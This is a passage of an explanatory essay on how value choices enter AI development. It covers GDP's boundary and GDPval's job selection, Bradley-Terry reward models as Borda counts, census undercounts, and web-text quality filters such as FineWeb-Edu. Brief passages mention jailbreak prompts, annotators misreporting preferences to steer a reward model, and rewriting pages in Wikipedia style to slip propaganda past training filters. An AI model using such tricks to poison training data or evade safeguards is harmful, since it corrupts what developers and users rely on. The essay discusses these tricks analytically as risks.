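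Reoffending is a harder case because there is no record of the crimes that police never detected. Researchers therefore can't compare released defendants' re-arrests with what they actually did. They can estimate how much policing differs between districts and test how far their conclusions depend on that estimate, but they can't use the re-arrest labels to check whether the estimate is right.

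## Common scales for different kinds of work and different people's preferences

The company behind the hospital software replaced its cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. Whoever builds such an index has to decide how many dollars of spending should count as much as one flare-up of a chronic condition. In 1998 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens analysed such decisions as commensuration, which means putting different kinds of things on a common scale, such as money or points.

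A common scale is often a weighted sum. If a case has qualities x₁ and x₂, its score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

When a score is a weighted sum of two qualities, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the weights set an exchange rate between them, because one extra unit of x₁ raises the score as much as w₁/w₂ extra units of x₂. A rubric that gives a medical answer three points for naming the likely cause and one for advising a visit to a doctor makes the diagnosis worth three times as much as the advice. Equal weights also set an exchange rate, and leaving a quality out gives it a weight of zero. Researchers can measure the qualities, but they can't derive the weights from those measurements, so contested values usually enter through the choice of weights.

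Some people refuse to name any exchange rate between things they value. Espeland studied the proposed Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation. The Yavapai who lived there would not put a price on their land, and the government eventually dropped the project. But a council with no common scale for comparing a clinic with a road still has to decide which to fund, and the money may go to whoever has better connections.

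### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, weights goods and services by price, so a $40 haircut counts as much as $40 of vegetables. Things that nobody sells have no price, so national accountants estimate one or leave them out. They follow an international manual, the System of National Accounts, whose "production boundary" separates the activities that count towards GDP from those that don't.

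GDP includes goods that households make for themselves, such as vegetables that a family grows and eats. It excludes most services that households provide for themselves, such as cooking, cleaning and looking after children or sick relatives. The main exception is housing. Statisticians estimate the rent that homeowners would pay as tenants and add it to GDP. GDP also includes a paid housekeeper's work, so national income falls if a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, as the economist Arthur Pigou pointed out in 1920.

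Marilyn Waring, an economist and former member of New Zealand's parliament, made the best-known criticism of the boundary in *If Women Counted* (1988). She contrasted a housewife who cooks, cleans and minds children all day with a soldier who sits underground waiting for an order to fire a nuclear missile. The accounts treat the soldier as productive and the housewife as unoccupied. Waring argued that governments overlook whatever their accounts leave out, and that most of the people they overlook in this way are women.

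National accountants have several reasons for leaving unpaid household work out of GDP. A family that cooks dinner eats it straight away, so the decision to cook has little effect on the rest of the economy. Estimates of the work's value also depend heavily on the method. An hour that a lawyer spends putting her daughter to bed might be worth $20 at a nanny's wage and $73 at her own. Adding huge estimated sums to GDP could also hide the recessions and booms that governments use it to track. Another concern was that if housework counted as production, nearly every adult would count as employed and unemployment would almost vanish. That concern is weaker now that labour statisticians class unpaid housework as work but not as employment.

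Leaving household production out of GDP affects its growth as well as its level. Benjamin Bridgman and colleagues at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that including it would have raised GDP by 39 percent in 1965 but only 26 percent in 2010. Many women had moved into paid jobs in between, so part of the growth in official GDP came from a shift from unpaid work that GDP leaves out to paid work that it counts.

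The 2025 revision of the manual still excludes unpaid household services, such as a father teaching his son to read, from GDP, but it encourages countries to publish separate accounts of them. It also deducts the depletion of natural resources when calculating net output. It treats data as an asset that companies produce, so a company that assembles a training dataset for its own use adds to GDP.

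### Which jobs GDPval tests

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test OpenAI built to measure how well AI models do paid work. The test has 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals from the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

OpenAI chose the occupations from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector, it looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted by their relevance, importance and frequency. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's own models, classified the tasks. Retail trade yielded only four occupations, so there are 44 in total.

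Every step gives some kinds of work a weight of zero. Unpaid care is in none of the nine sectors because GDP doesn't count it. Education isn't one of the nine either, and the list includes no schoolteachers. About four million home health and personal care aides earn roughly $140 billion in total. They would rank second in the health sector but are missing, presumably because their work is mostly physical. Registered nurses are included, but only for the part of nursing that produces a document. The team also dropped 70 residual "All Other" occupations before choosing.

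GDPval's restriction to digital work is understandable, since the models it tested could only work on a computer. The restriction to paid work is harder to justify for a general-purpose chatbot. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, found that more than 70 percent of messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts in mid-2025 were unrelated to a job. GDPval is a reasonable test of how AI might affect employers' costs but a poor guide to how well AI serves most of its users.

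GDP and wages determine which occupations are included, but each included occupation has equal weight. Real estate has the largest share of GDP, 13.8 percent, partly because GDP includes the estimated rent of homeowners. One of the sector's five occupations is concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year. Registered nurses earn $323 billion, but both occupations supply the same number of tasks.

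Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that 44 occupations with 30 tasks each are a limited first sample. The test leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. Its instructions are also unusually complete. When the team cut them to an average of 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

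Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, object to GDPval's approach for a different reason from Waring's. They think it is a mistake to base a general benchmark on shares of GDP because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields. Their benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. It chooses fields by where AI is forecast to make money instead of by the current size of each sector. That makes sense for investors, but it gives even less weight to work that pays badly.

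The choice of tasks matters less if the same models do well whatever the tasks are. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on synthetic benchmarks for individual occupations had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's scores for the same occupations. This agreement is substantial, but a different set of tasks could still change which model looks best for a given job.

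### What an hour of work is worth

OpenAI put a price on each GDPval task by multiplying the hours an expert needs by the median hourly wage in that occupation. In the 2024 wage data it used, the median was roughly $73 for lawyers and $28 for child, family and school social workers, so an hour of legal work counts as much as about 2.6 hours of social work.

Wages are the right common scale for an employer deciding whether to buy an AI system, because they are what the hours of work cost. But they are a poor measure of how much the work matters to the people it affects. A report on whether a child is safe at home may matter far more than a contract review that takes just as long.

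GDPval's headline score is the share of comparisons that a model wins or ties, so the prices don't affect it. They do affect the results of *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), which used the 220 public GDPval tasks to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. The paper credited a model with a task's full price if an AI judge rated its work at least as good as the expert's, and with nothing otherwise. It reported the expert hours saved as well as the dollars. The table shows results for GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in three of the paper's 13 job categories.

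| Category | Net dollar value per task | Expert hours saved per task |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | $55.40 | 0.56 |
| Community and social service | $53.12 | 1.74 |
| Personal care and service | $53.92 | 2.87 |

The three categories are almost equal in dollars, but the model saved five times as many hours in personal care as in legal work. Each figure comes from only five or ten tasks, and the 95 percent interval for legal work runs from $7 to $118, so the ranking could easily change with other tasks. The example still shows that the choice of unit can greatly change how the categories compare.

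Averaging across occupations requires another set of weights. Zeinali and colleagues gave each sector its share of GDP and divided that share among the sector's occupations by employment. They left out wages because wages already determine each task's price, and using them twice would have given highly paid jobs extra influence. This was sensible, but weighting by sector GDP still produces odd results. Concierges and recreation workers number about 350,000 and get 3.9 percent of the total weight. Nurses, nurse practitioners and pharmacists number 3.9 million and get 6.1 percent, so the first group counts about seven times as much per worker.

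The same project released GDPWorks, a set of 83 more tasks created by the company Snorkel AI. It adds 36 occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, which brings the total to 80. The new tasks take experts a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.3 for GDPval. Zeinali and colleagues note that GDPWorks is not a GDP-weighted sample, and they didn't use it for their results.

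### From test tasks to training tasks

GDPval is a test set, so its choice of occupations affects a model only if developers train on similar tasks or use the scores to guide training. There is some evidence that they do. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the company further trained an internal, experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. The announcement gives no details of the training data.

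There is more direct evidence from outside OpenAI. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, built more than 10,000 computer tasks for training and testing AI agents and used GDP to select the software. They began by dividing US GDP among about 900 occupations in proportion to total wages. For each program, they then added up, over all occupations,

occupation's GDP × share of work done on a computer × share of that work in the program's category × program's share of the category

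In an example with invented figures, accountants represent $200 billion, do 90 percent of their work on computers and spend 40 percent of that computer work on spreadsheets. Excel has 80 percent of spreadsheet use, so accountants add $57.6 billion to Excel's total. In the actual calculation, a language model with web search estimated the spreadsheet and Excel shares.

The researchers chose 200 programs, partly by this total and partly to cover all 22 major occupation groups. They then had a large model attempt the training tasks and used about 2,000 of its successful attempts to train a small model, which outperformed models twice its size. Here a measure of economic value helped determine a model's training data. Its influence was limited, however, because covering every group brought in low-wage occupations, and the trained model also improved on software that was not in its training data.

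In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) wanted to choose physical activities for robots to practise in simulation. They addressed the production boundary explicitly, noting that paid work leaves out much of what people do, including cooking, cleaning and caring for others. For these activities they used a government survey of how Americans spend their time. They kept the hours separate from the dollar figures for paid work because combining them would need "an arbitrary exchange rate".

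Keeping the two scales separate is honest, but it only postpones the choice of how to weigh them against each other. The researchers selected 120 simulations to build, and someone had to decide how many would represent everyday activities. A robot company that builds 20 simulations of housework and 100 of paid jobs has implicitly decided how much each kind of work counts relative to the other.

### One score from many comparisons

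Reward models put people's preferences on a common scale by turning choices between pairs of responses into a score for each response. Developers commonly get these scores from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score u, and the probability that someone prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = exp(u_a) / (exp(u_a) + exp(u_b))

The chance that an annotator chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each option a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices as well as possible.

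The formula works well if everyone has roughly the same taste and sometimes makes mistakes. It is less suitable when people want different things. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 40, so a majority prefers A to either rival. But everyone prefers B to C. Adding up each response's share of the votes across its two contests gives

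- A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- C: 0.4 + 0.0 = 0.4

If annotators see every pair equally often, B has the highest fitted score. With B's score set to 0, A's is about −0.31 and C's is about −1.55.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks A and B in the wrong order. No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages, so training produces the scores that fit them best overall.

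B comes first because of how the fitting works. Write p(a, b) for the share of annotators who prefer a to b, and σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns a difference in scores into a probability. At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero, and that requires, for every response a,

Σ p(a, b) = Σ σ(u_a − u_b)

where both sums run over all the other responses b. The left side is a's actual total of vote shares, and the right side is the total the model predicts for it. Adding σ(0) = ½ to the right side, as if a had also competed against itself, makes it the same increasing function of u_a for every response. A response with a higher total must therefore have a higher score.

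Ranking options by these totals is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard preference learning follows this rule whenever the model's input lacks something that affects people's choices. They call this missing information "hidden context", and it may be who the annotator is or what instructions they had. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally sampled pairs and a model that can give each response any score, so it is only an approximate guide to real reward models.

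### What the Borda count does to preferences

There is a case for putting B first, since B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40 percent of people like A least. Borda's contemporary Condorcet thought that an option that beats every rival should win, which would favor A. Choosing between the two rules means deciding whether satisfying a majority matters more than avoiding an outcome that a large minority dislikes. A team that fits Bradley-Terry scores makes this choice in Borda's favor, perhaps without knowing it.

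The result also depends on which responses are in the dataset. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. Including C makes B the winner, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed and C is not a serious contender. The scores also depend on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B get equal scores, and any more often puts A ahead. Engineers may choose the pairs for convenience or to save money, and their choice can determine whose favourite the language model learns to produce.

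Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most say they would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot is trained to mention the grant less. If 80 percent of users gain 1 point from the other content and 20 percent gain 10 points from the grant information, the average gain is 0.8 for the other content and 2 for the grant. The comparisons still favour the other content by 80 to 20, because each person's choice counts once.

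Collecting numerical ratings could fix this if annotators all used the rating scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's utilities by least squares recovers the average. But one person's 9 may express the same enthusiasm as another's 7, so the developer would be making another assumption about how to compare people.

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who like A best say they like B least, the totals become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A wins. Paid annotators have little reason to do this and rarely know how their answers will affect the model. A campaign group whose members rate a chatbot's political answers would have more reason to try.

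Hidden context can come from the developer's own instructions. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, released a preference dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets must balance helpfulness against harmlessness, and that balance depends partly on the number of comparisons in each set. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this dataset to train a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. The range was wide where the two aims conflicted. Penalizing responses with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

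### Other ways to combine preferences

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, offers many alternatives to the Borda count. In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that AI developers should use the theory to choose deliberately how to combine people's preferences. The same year, Luise Ge and colleagues showed that Bradley-Terry fitting can fail even the very mild requirement that if everyone prefers one response to another, it should get the higher score. This can happen when scores must be a weighted sum of a response's features.

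In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative that doesn't use scores. It trains a language model to give responses that no rival model's responses would beat more than half the time. In the example above, it would always choose A. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues suggested learning a separate reward model for each group and maximizing the reward of whichever group does worst. If each place in a ranking is worth one point, this method would choose B. A developer could also give each group its own favourite.

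| Method | What the 60% get | What the 40% get |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry score, pairs sampled equally | B | B |
| A response that no rival beats | A | A |
| Best result for the worse-off group | B | B |
| A separate score for each group | A | B |

Research in 2025 moved towards keeping more than one score. Daniel Halpern and colleagues proposed training several reward models whose disagreements match those among people. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, about 60 percent of the reward models should too. André Barreto and colleagues represented each person's reward as a weighted sum of features that everyone shares. The weights capture how each person trades off features such as brevity and detail, and the system can estimate a new user's weights from a small number of comparisons.

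Other researchers tried to repair the single score. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues showed in 2025 that adding near-copies of a response to a dataset can distort the other responses' scores. They proposed giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours. This would reduce the influence of whoever generates the candidate responses, but it wouldn't settle whether A or B should win.

### The case for a single score

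A company that releases one model has to choose a default response, and a single score is an easy and workable way to choose it. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so every alternative also has flaws. For instance, a rule may pick a response that 40 percent of people rank last.

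Disagreement between annotators is also partly noise. Even the professionals who graded GDPval agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. A system that treats every disagreement as a difference in values would treat some people's mistakes as their preferences. Personal scores require information about each user and could train a chatbot to tell people what they already believe. On some questions, such as whether to explain how to make a weapon, a developer has good reason not to defer to each user's preferences.

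Adding the missing context to the model's input can solve part of the problem while keeping the single score. If a student says her family has little money, and the annotators knew this when they compared responses, a reward model can learn to favour the Pell Grant information for her. This doesn't help users who say nothing about themselves, or people who disagree even when they know all the relevant facts.

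Developers could find out how much the choice of rule matters by having several people rank the same sets of responses and counting how often the rules select different winners. Many preference datasets can't be used for this because they have only one judgement for each pair.

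## Rules that decide which text is good enough to learn from

Long before annotators compare responses for the later rounds of training, developers decide which web pages the model will learn from. Census statisticians would call this a question of coverage, meaning how much of a population a count reaches and whom it leaves out.

### People a census misses

The Census Bureau estimated that its 2020 count of the US population was within about a quarter of a percent of the truth, but the errors were much larger for some groups. The census missed a net total of about 5.0 percent of Hispanic people, 3.3 percent of Black people and 5.6 percent of Native Americans living on reservations, while it counted about 1.6 percent too many non-Hispanic White people. Such errors can occur when a family with a second home fills in two forms, or when no relative lists a child who moves between their homes.

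The bureau estimates these errors by surveying a sample of areas again and matching the people it finds to census records. Say the census finds n₁ people in an area, the survey finds n₂, and m people appear in both. If being missed by one has nothing to do with being missed by the other, the census should have found the same share of the survey's people as of all N residents. So m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, and

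N ≈ n₁n₂/m

If the census finds 810 people and the survey finds 450, with 405 in both, the estimate is 810 × 450 / 405 = 900 residents. But if another 100 people avoid all census and survey workers, the true number is 1,000 and the estimate leaves out all 100 of them.

People disagree about correcting the count partly because of such assumptions. In 1991 the US commerce secretary refused to adjust the 1990 census, against the advice of the bureau's director, and the Supreme Court later upheld his decision. For 2000, the bureau first estimated a net undercount of about 1.2 percent. After finding many more duplicate records, it changed this to a net overcount of about 0.5 percent, so an adjustment based on the first estimate would have made the total less accurate. Supporters of adjustment reply that leaving the count alone is also a choice that repeatedly deprives the same groups of money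 and political representation.

Web text has a coverage problem too, but its omissions are easier to examine than those of a census, because anyone with the original crawl can look at the pages a filter removed. Coverage is harder to define, however. A census office knows whom it is supposed to count, but nobody has agreed what population of text a language model should learn from, so there is no population size to measure against. Developers also leave out most pages on purpose because they consider them poor.

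### Lists of banned words and sites

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of billions of web pages. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow et al., 2026) describes building a small German language model and reports what each filter removed from one Common Crawl release. Of the release's 2.3 billion pages, 19.2 million were in German. Rules about form, such as a minimum number of words and a limit on bullet points, removed most of these, leaving 3.7 million. A list of banned web addresses then removed 1.1 percent of the remaining pages, and a profanity filter removed 0.9 percent of the rest. Deleting near-duplicates reduced the total to 1.9 million.

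Lists of banned words and sites can do harm even when they remove few pages, if those pages come mostly from the same groups of people. The best-known case is C4, an English dataset made from a web crawl of April 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4's makers discarded every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", and that such filtering disproportionately removes text by and about minority groups. A rule that removes pages for a single word can't distinguish pornography from advice for survivors of sexual assault if both use the word.

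Gold and colleagues apply the same list less strictly. They remove a page only if more than one word in 200 is on the list, so that an isolated swear word doesn't disqualify a long article. This is an improvement, but a short page of health advice could still exceed the limit.

Abadji, Ortiz Suárez and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* that the UT1 list of banned addresses, which they and Gold and colleagues both use, usually serves to control internet access in schools. Its adult section alone has about 3.7 million entries, and it includes some sites that merely host users' posts. A school has good reason to block a whole site if a tenth of it is pornographic, but a developer who wants training text could keep the other nine tenths.

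*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a still stricter use. The team blocked any site where more than 0.5 percent of pages contained a banned expression, and acknowledged in a footnote that this excluded many harmless sites. It accepted these errors to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models, and it deserves credit for writing down which mistake it preferred to make.

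### The filter behind GPT-3

Word lists can only identify bad pages. To find good ones for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a small model, called a classifier, to tell Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit apart from random web pages. OpenAI then treated pages that resembled the first group as high quality.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher. The separate effects were modest. The average score was about one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Together, all the school and neighbourhood factors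 explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

Subject matter had far larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than ones about food. In a set of 12,100 English exam essays, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score much better than the examiners' mark did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored very high, and essays on whether to travel in a group scored low. The filter gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, and it marked down Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays.

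This is strong evidence that the filter measured genre and topic more than any quality a reader would recognize. It is weaker evidence about how much text the filter took from poorer communities, because school newspapers are unusual writing and the sampled schools all used the same website template.

### How FineWeb-Edu scores a page

Newer filters define quality with a written description instead of example texts. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the most influential public filter of this kind. The team first built FineWeb, a cleaned collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 96 Common Crawl releases, then selected its educational text in four steps.

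1. Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, read 460,000 pages and gave each a score from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. A much smaller model learned to predict these scores from 410,000 of the pages.
3. The team tested the small model on the other 50,000, treating Llama's scores as ground truth.
4. They ran it on all of FineWeb, rounded the results to whole numbers and dropped every page below 3.

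The remaining 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the original, became FineWeb-Edu. Llama, rather than people, scored all the pages used to train and test the small model, so the model's test score of 82 percent on F1 (a measure that penalizes both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages) shows that it imitates Llama well.

Under its instructions, Llama awards points one at a time. A page needs the third point to be kept, and that point goes to text that is "appropriate for educational use and introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". The text must also be coherent, and it may resemble a textbook introduction or a basic tutorial. For the fourth point, the ideas must not be too advanced for grade-school pupils. Penedo and colleagues chose grade-school level because they didn't want Llama to favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of scientific papers.

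The criterion therefore gives higher scores to pages that teach school subjects the way schools do. None of the five points depends on whether the page is true. A clear account of a discredited theory of history could score 4, while a tenant's accurate post about getting a deposit back might score 1. Ranking the first page above the second depends on a contested value, unlike a rule against garbled text.

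FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, law, entertainment and travel. Penedo and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each dataset and used perplexity to compare how well the two models predicted various kinds of text. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 100 means the model predicts as well as someone guessing among 100 equally likely tokens.

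| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets labelled "white" | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The educational filter made the model worse at predicting both African American English tweets and "white" tweets. Perplexity on the African American English tweets was 2.5 times as high as on the "white" ones before filtering and 3.0 times as high afterwards. Most of the disparity therefore came from the web itself or from earlier steps, and the filter added to it. The filter also made the model worse at predicting posts from misogynist forums, though few developers will object to that.

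### The Wikipedia-style test

If the score measures educational value, it should change only a little when a page is rewritten in another style without new information. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random FineWeb pages. They had a large language model rewrite each page in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep every fact, add none and stay close to the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

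| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted at a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract reports about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results report that figure for one of the Nvidia classifiers, so 6 percent is probably right. Even 6 percent is a lot for a filter that keeps only about 9 percent of FineWeb's text.

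One of the rewritten pages was a customer's happy review of a chocolate and rose tea. In the original, which scored 0.52, the writer moved the chocolate chips from the filter straight into the cup. The new version, which had a heading about the "preparation and experience" of a notable cup of tea, scored 2.76. FineWeb-Edu's filter would round that to 3 and keep the page. A lesson plan on binary code, which was already educational, scored almost the same before and after rewriting.

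Some of the increase is legitimate, because the criteria explicitly reward clear organization and the rewriting may have added it. The rewriting model may sometimes have broken its instructions. But it is hard to see what a pupil would learn from the second tea review that the first didn't teach. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also warn that people could use the trick to get propaganda into training data.

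They then had three master's students rate each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's criteria. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, where trouble was most likely, so the gap may be smaller across the whole web. It still suggests that some of the fault lies with Llama's labels, not only with the classifier trained to copy them.

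### One scale in many languages

Developers working in other languages have adopted FineWeb-Edu's scale, often along with its wording. Gold and colleagues translated the prompt into German, including its school levels. They rendered "primary school to grade school", two terms for nearly the same level, as primary or secondary school. But a text can still earn the fourth point only if it is no harder than *Grundschule* material, and most German children leave *Grundschule* at about ten.

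AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, kept the English prompt for Arabic text because a translated version produced lower scores and the model followed it less well. Filtering raised their test model's average accuracy on ten Arabic benchmarks from 34.0 to 34.7 percent. Chance may account for a good part of that gain, because the average varied with a standard deviation of 0.35 points when they repeated training on different samples of their final dataset.

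The most ambitious extension, *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025), covers 35 European languages. Fifteen trained annotators scored 511 English pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and the team machine-translated the pages into the other languages to check whether language models would score them similarly. In nearly every language, several models' rankings agreed well with the annotators' scores. This is good evidence that the models can read Latvian, but it doesn't show whether they can recognize a good page originally written in Latvian, because the annotators rated none. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the cost of annotating at that scale.

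Language models rank pages in much the same order but score them differently, so a page that gets 3 from one may get 2 from another. Ali and colleagues conclude that a fixed cut-off such as 3 can't be assumed to work generally without extensive testing, and they keep a chosen percentage of pages instead. Gold and colleagues settled on a cut-off of 2, which kept 17 percent of their words. A cut-off of 3 would have kept 4 percent without improving the model further.

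Gold and colleagues then had a language model rewrite pages that had narrowly failed, with scores between 1.5 and 2, as textbooks for experts, textbooks for ten-year-olds or blog posts. Models trained on the rewritten pages did as well as models trained on pages that had passed. In the Wikipedia-style test, it is a flaw that a change of presentation can get a page past the filter, but here it is a way to produce training data, which is useful for a language with less text than English. A preference for textbook prose now also influences how the training data are written, and Gold and colleagues think the rewriting probably removed colloquial language.

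### Why filtered text trains better models

Defenders of these filters reply that the filters work. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 33 percent for the one trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57 percent, compared with 46. It also reached a given MMLU score with far less text than models trained on rival datasets, which saves money and electricity.

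In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released in 2025, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) investigated why filtering helps. They used GPT-3-style filters, which learn to separate a small reference set of good text from ordinary web text. With several reference sets, strict filtering made models better at benchmarks but worse at predicting the reference set itself. This casts doubt on most people's assumption that such filters work by finding pages like the reference set.

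The explanation lies in what the classifier computes. Let p_R be how common a kind of page is in the reference set and p_W how common it is on the web. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers from each gives the page a score of

s = p_R / (p_R + p_W)

Suppose general introductions make up 4 percent of both the reference set and the web, while worked physics problems make up 1 percent of the reference set and 0.1 percent of the web. The introductions score 0.5 and the physics problems 0.91. The filter ranks the physics problems higher because they are so rare on the web, even though they are only a quarter as common as the introductions in the reference set it is meant to match. Filtering therefore favors the part of the reference set that is least like the ordinary web, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that this part was also the most similar to the benchmarks.

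They also tried a stricter test of quality. If one text is better to learn from than another, a model trained on the better text should predict even the worse text more accurately than a model trained on the worse text. This was mostly true when they made bad text by shuffling the words of some documents, but not when they used the filters' rankings to separate better text from worse. They conclude that such filtering improves alignment with the evaluations and is mainly useful for removing bad pages. This explanation may apply only partly to FineWeb-Edu, because its classifier learns from Llama's grades instead of a reference set.

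### What counts as a better model

Penedo and colleagues used benchmark scores throughout to decide what to keep. They tried 16 simple rules about punctuation, line length and repetition and adopted the three that raised the average score most. They chose the cut-off of 3 for FineWeb-Edu in the same way. A model trained on text selected for grade-school material will naturally do well on ARC, which consists of grade-school science questions, but a model trained without that filter does better on Reddit posts and tweets.

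The gains reflect more than teaching to the test. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) compared three filters for German text. The first kept any coherent page, the second kept pages rich in information, and the third used criteria like FineWeb-Edu's. They trained a small model on 100 billion tokens from each, repeating text when a filter kept too little. They tested the models on six benchmarks. After training the models further as assistants, they also tested them on 1,000 requests, including creative writing and coding, and had other language models judge whether the answers were correct.

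| Filter | Pages kept | School science (ARC-Easy) | Last word of a story passage (LAMBADA) | Average of six benchmarks | Correct assistant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.1 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 9.1% |
| Coherence | 60.6% | 42.7 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 12.4% |
| Information value | 8.8% | 46.2 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 13.7% |
| Educational quality | 6.1% | 50.9 | 36.5 | 38.6 | 14.2% |

The educational filter beat unfiltered text on every measure, including the assistant requests, which were not school exams. But removing incoherent pages, which few would object to, provided half of the average benchmark gain and almost two thirds of the gain on assistant requests. Also selecting for informative text brought the benchmark gain to 86 percent of the total. The preference for school-like text added about half a point to the benchmark average, raising the science score by almost five points but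 lowering the story score by two.

These results come from single training runs of a small model, so the smaller differences may be noise. They still suggest that a developer can get most of the benefit of filtering without requiring text to resemble a lesson. Aynetdinov and colleagues designed the looser filters after reading FineWeb-Edu's low-scoring pages and noticing that a fair number contained useful information but weren't written in a teaching style.

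Penedo and colleagues released both FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, so other developers can use either or mix them. They also acknowledge that tests closer to how people use language models might be a more reliable guide than academic benchmarks. A company building an assistant for tenants could train one small model on each dataset and see which gives better answers about deposits.

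## How questions, their order and the choice of labeller change the data

Most labels begin as answers to a question. To build FineWeb-Edu, for example, its makers had Llama answer the same written question about 460,000 web pages. Pollsters have known since the 1940s that a small change in a question can produce very different answers.

### Forbidding a speech and not allowing it

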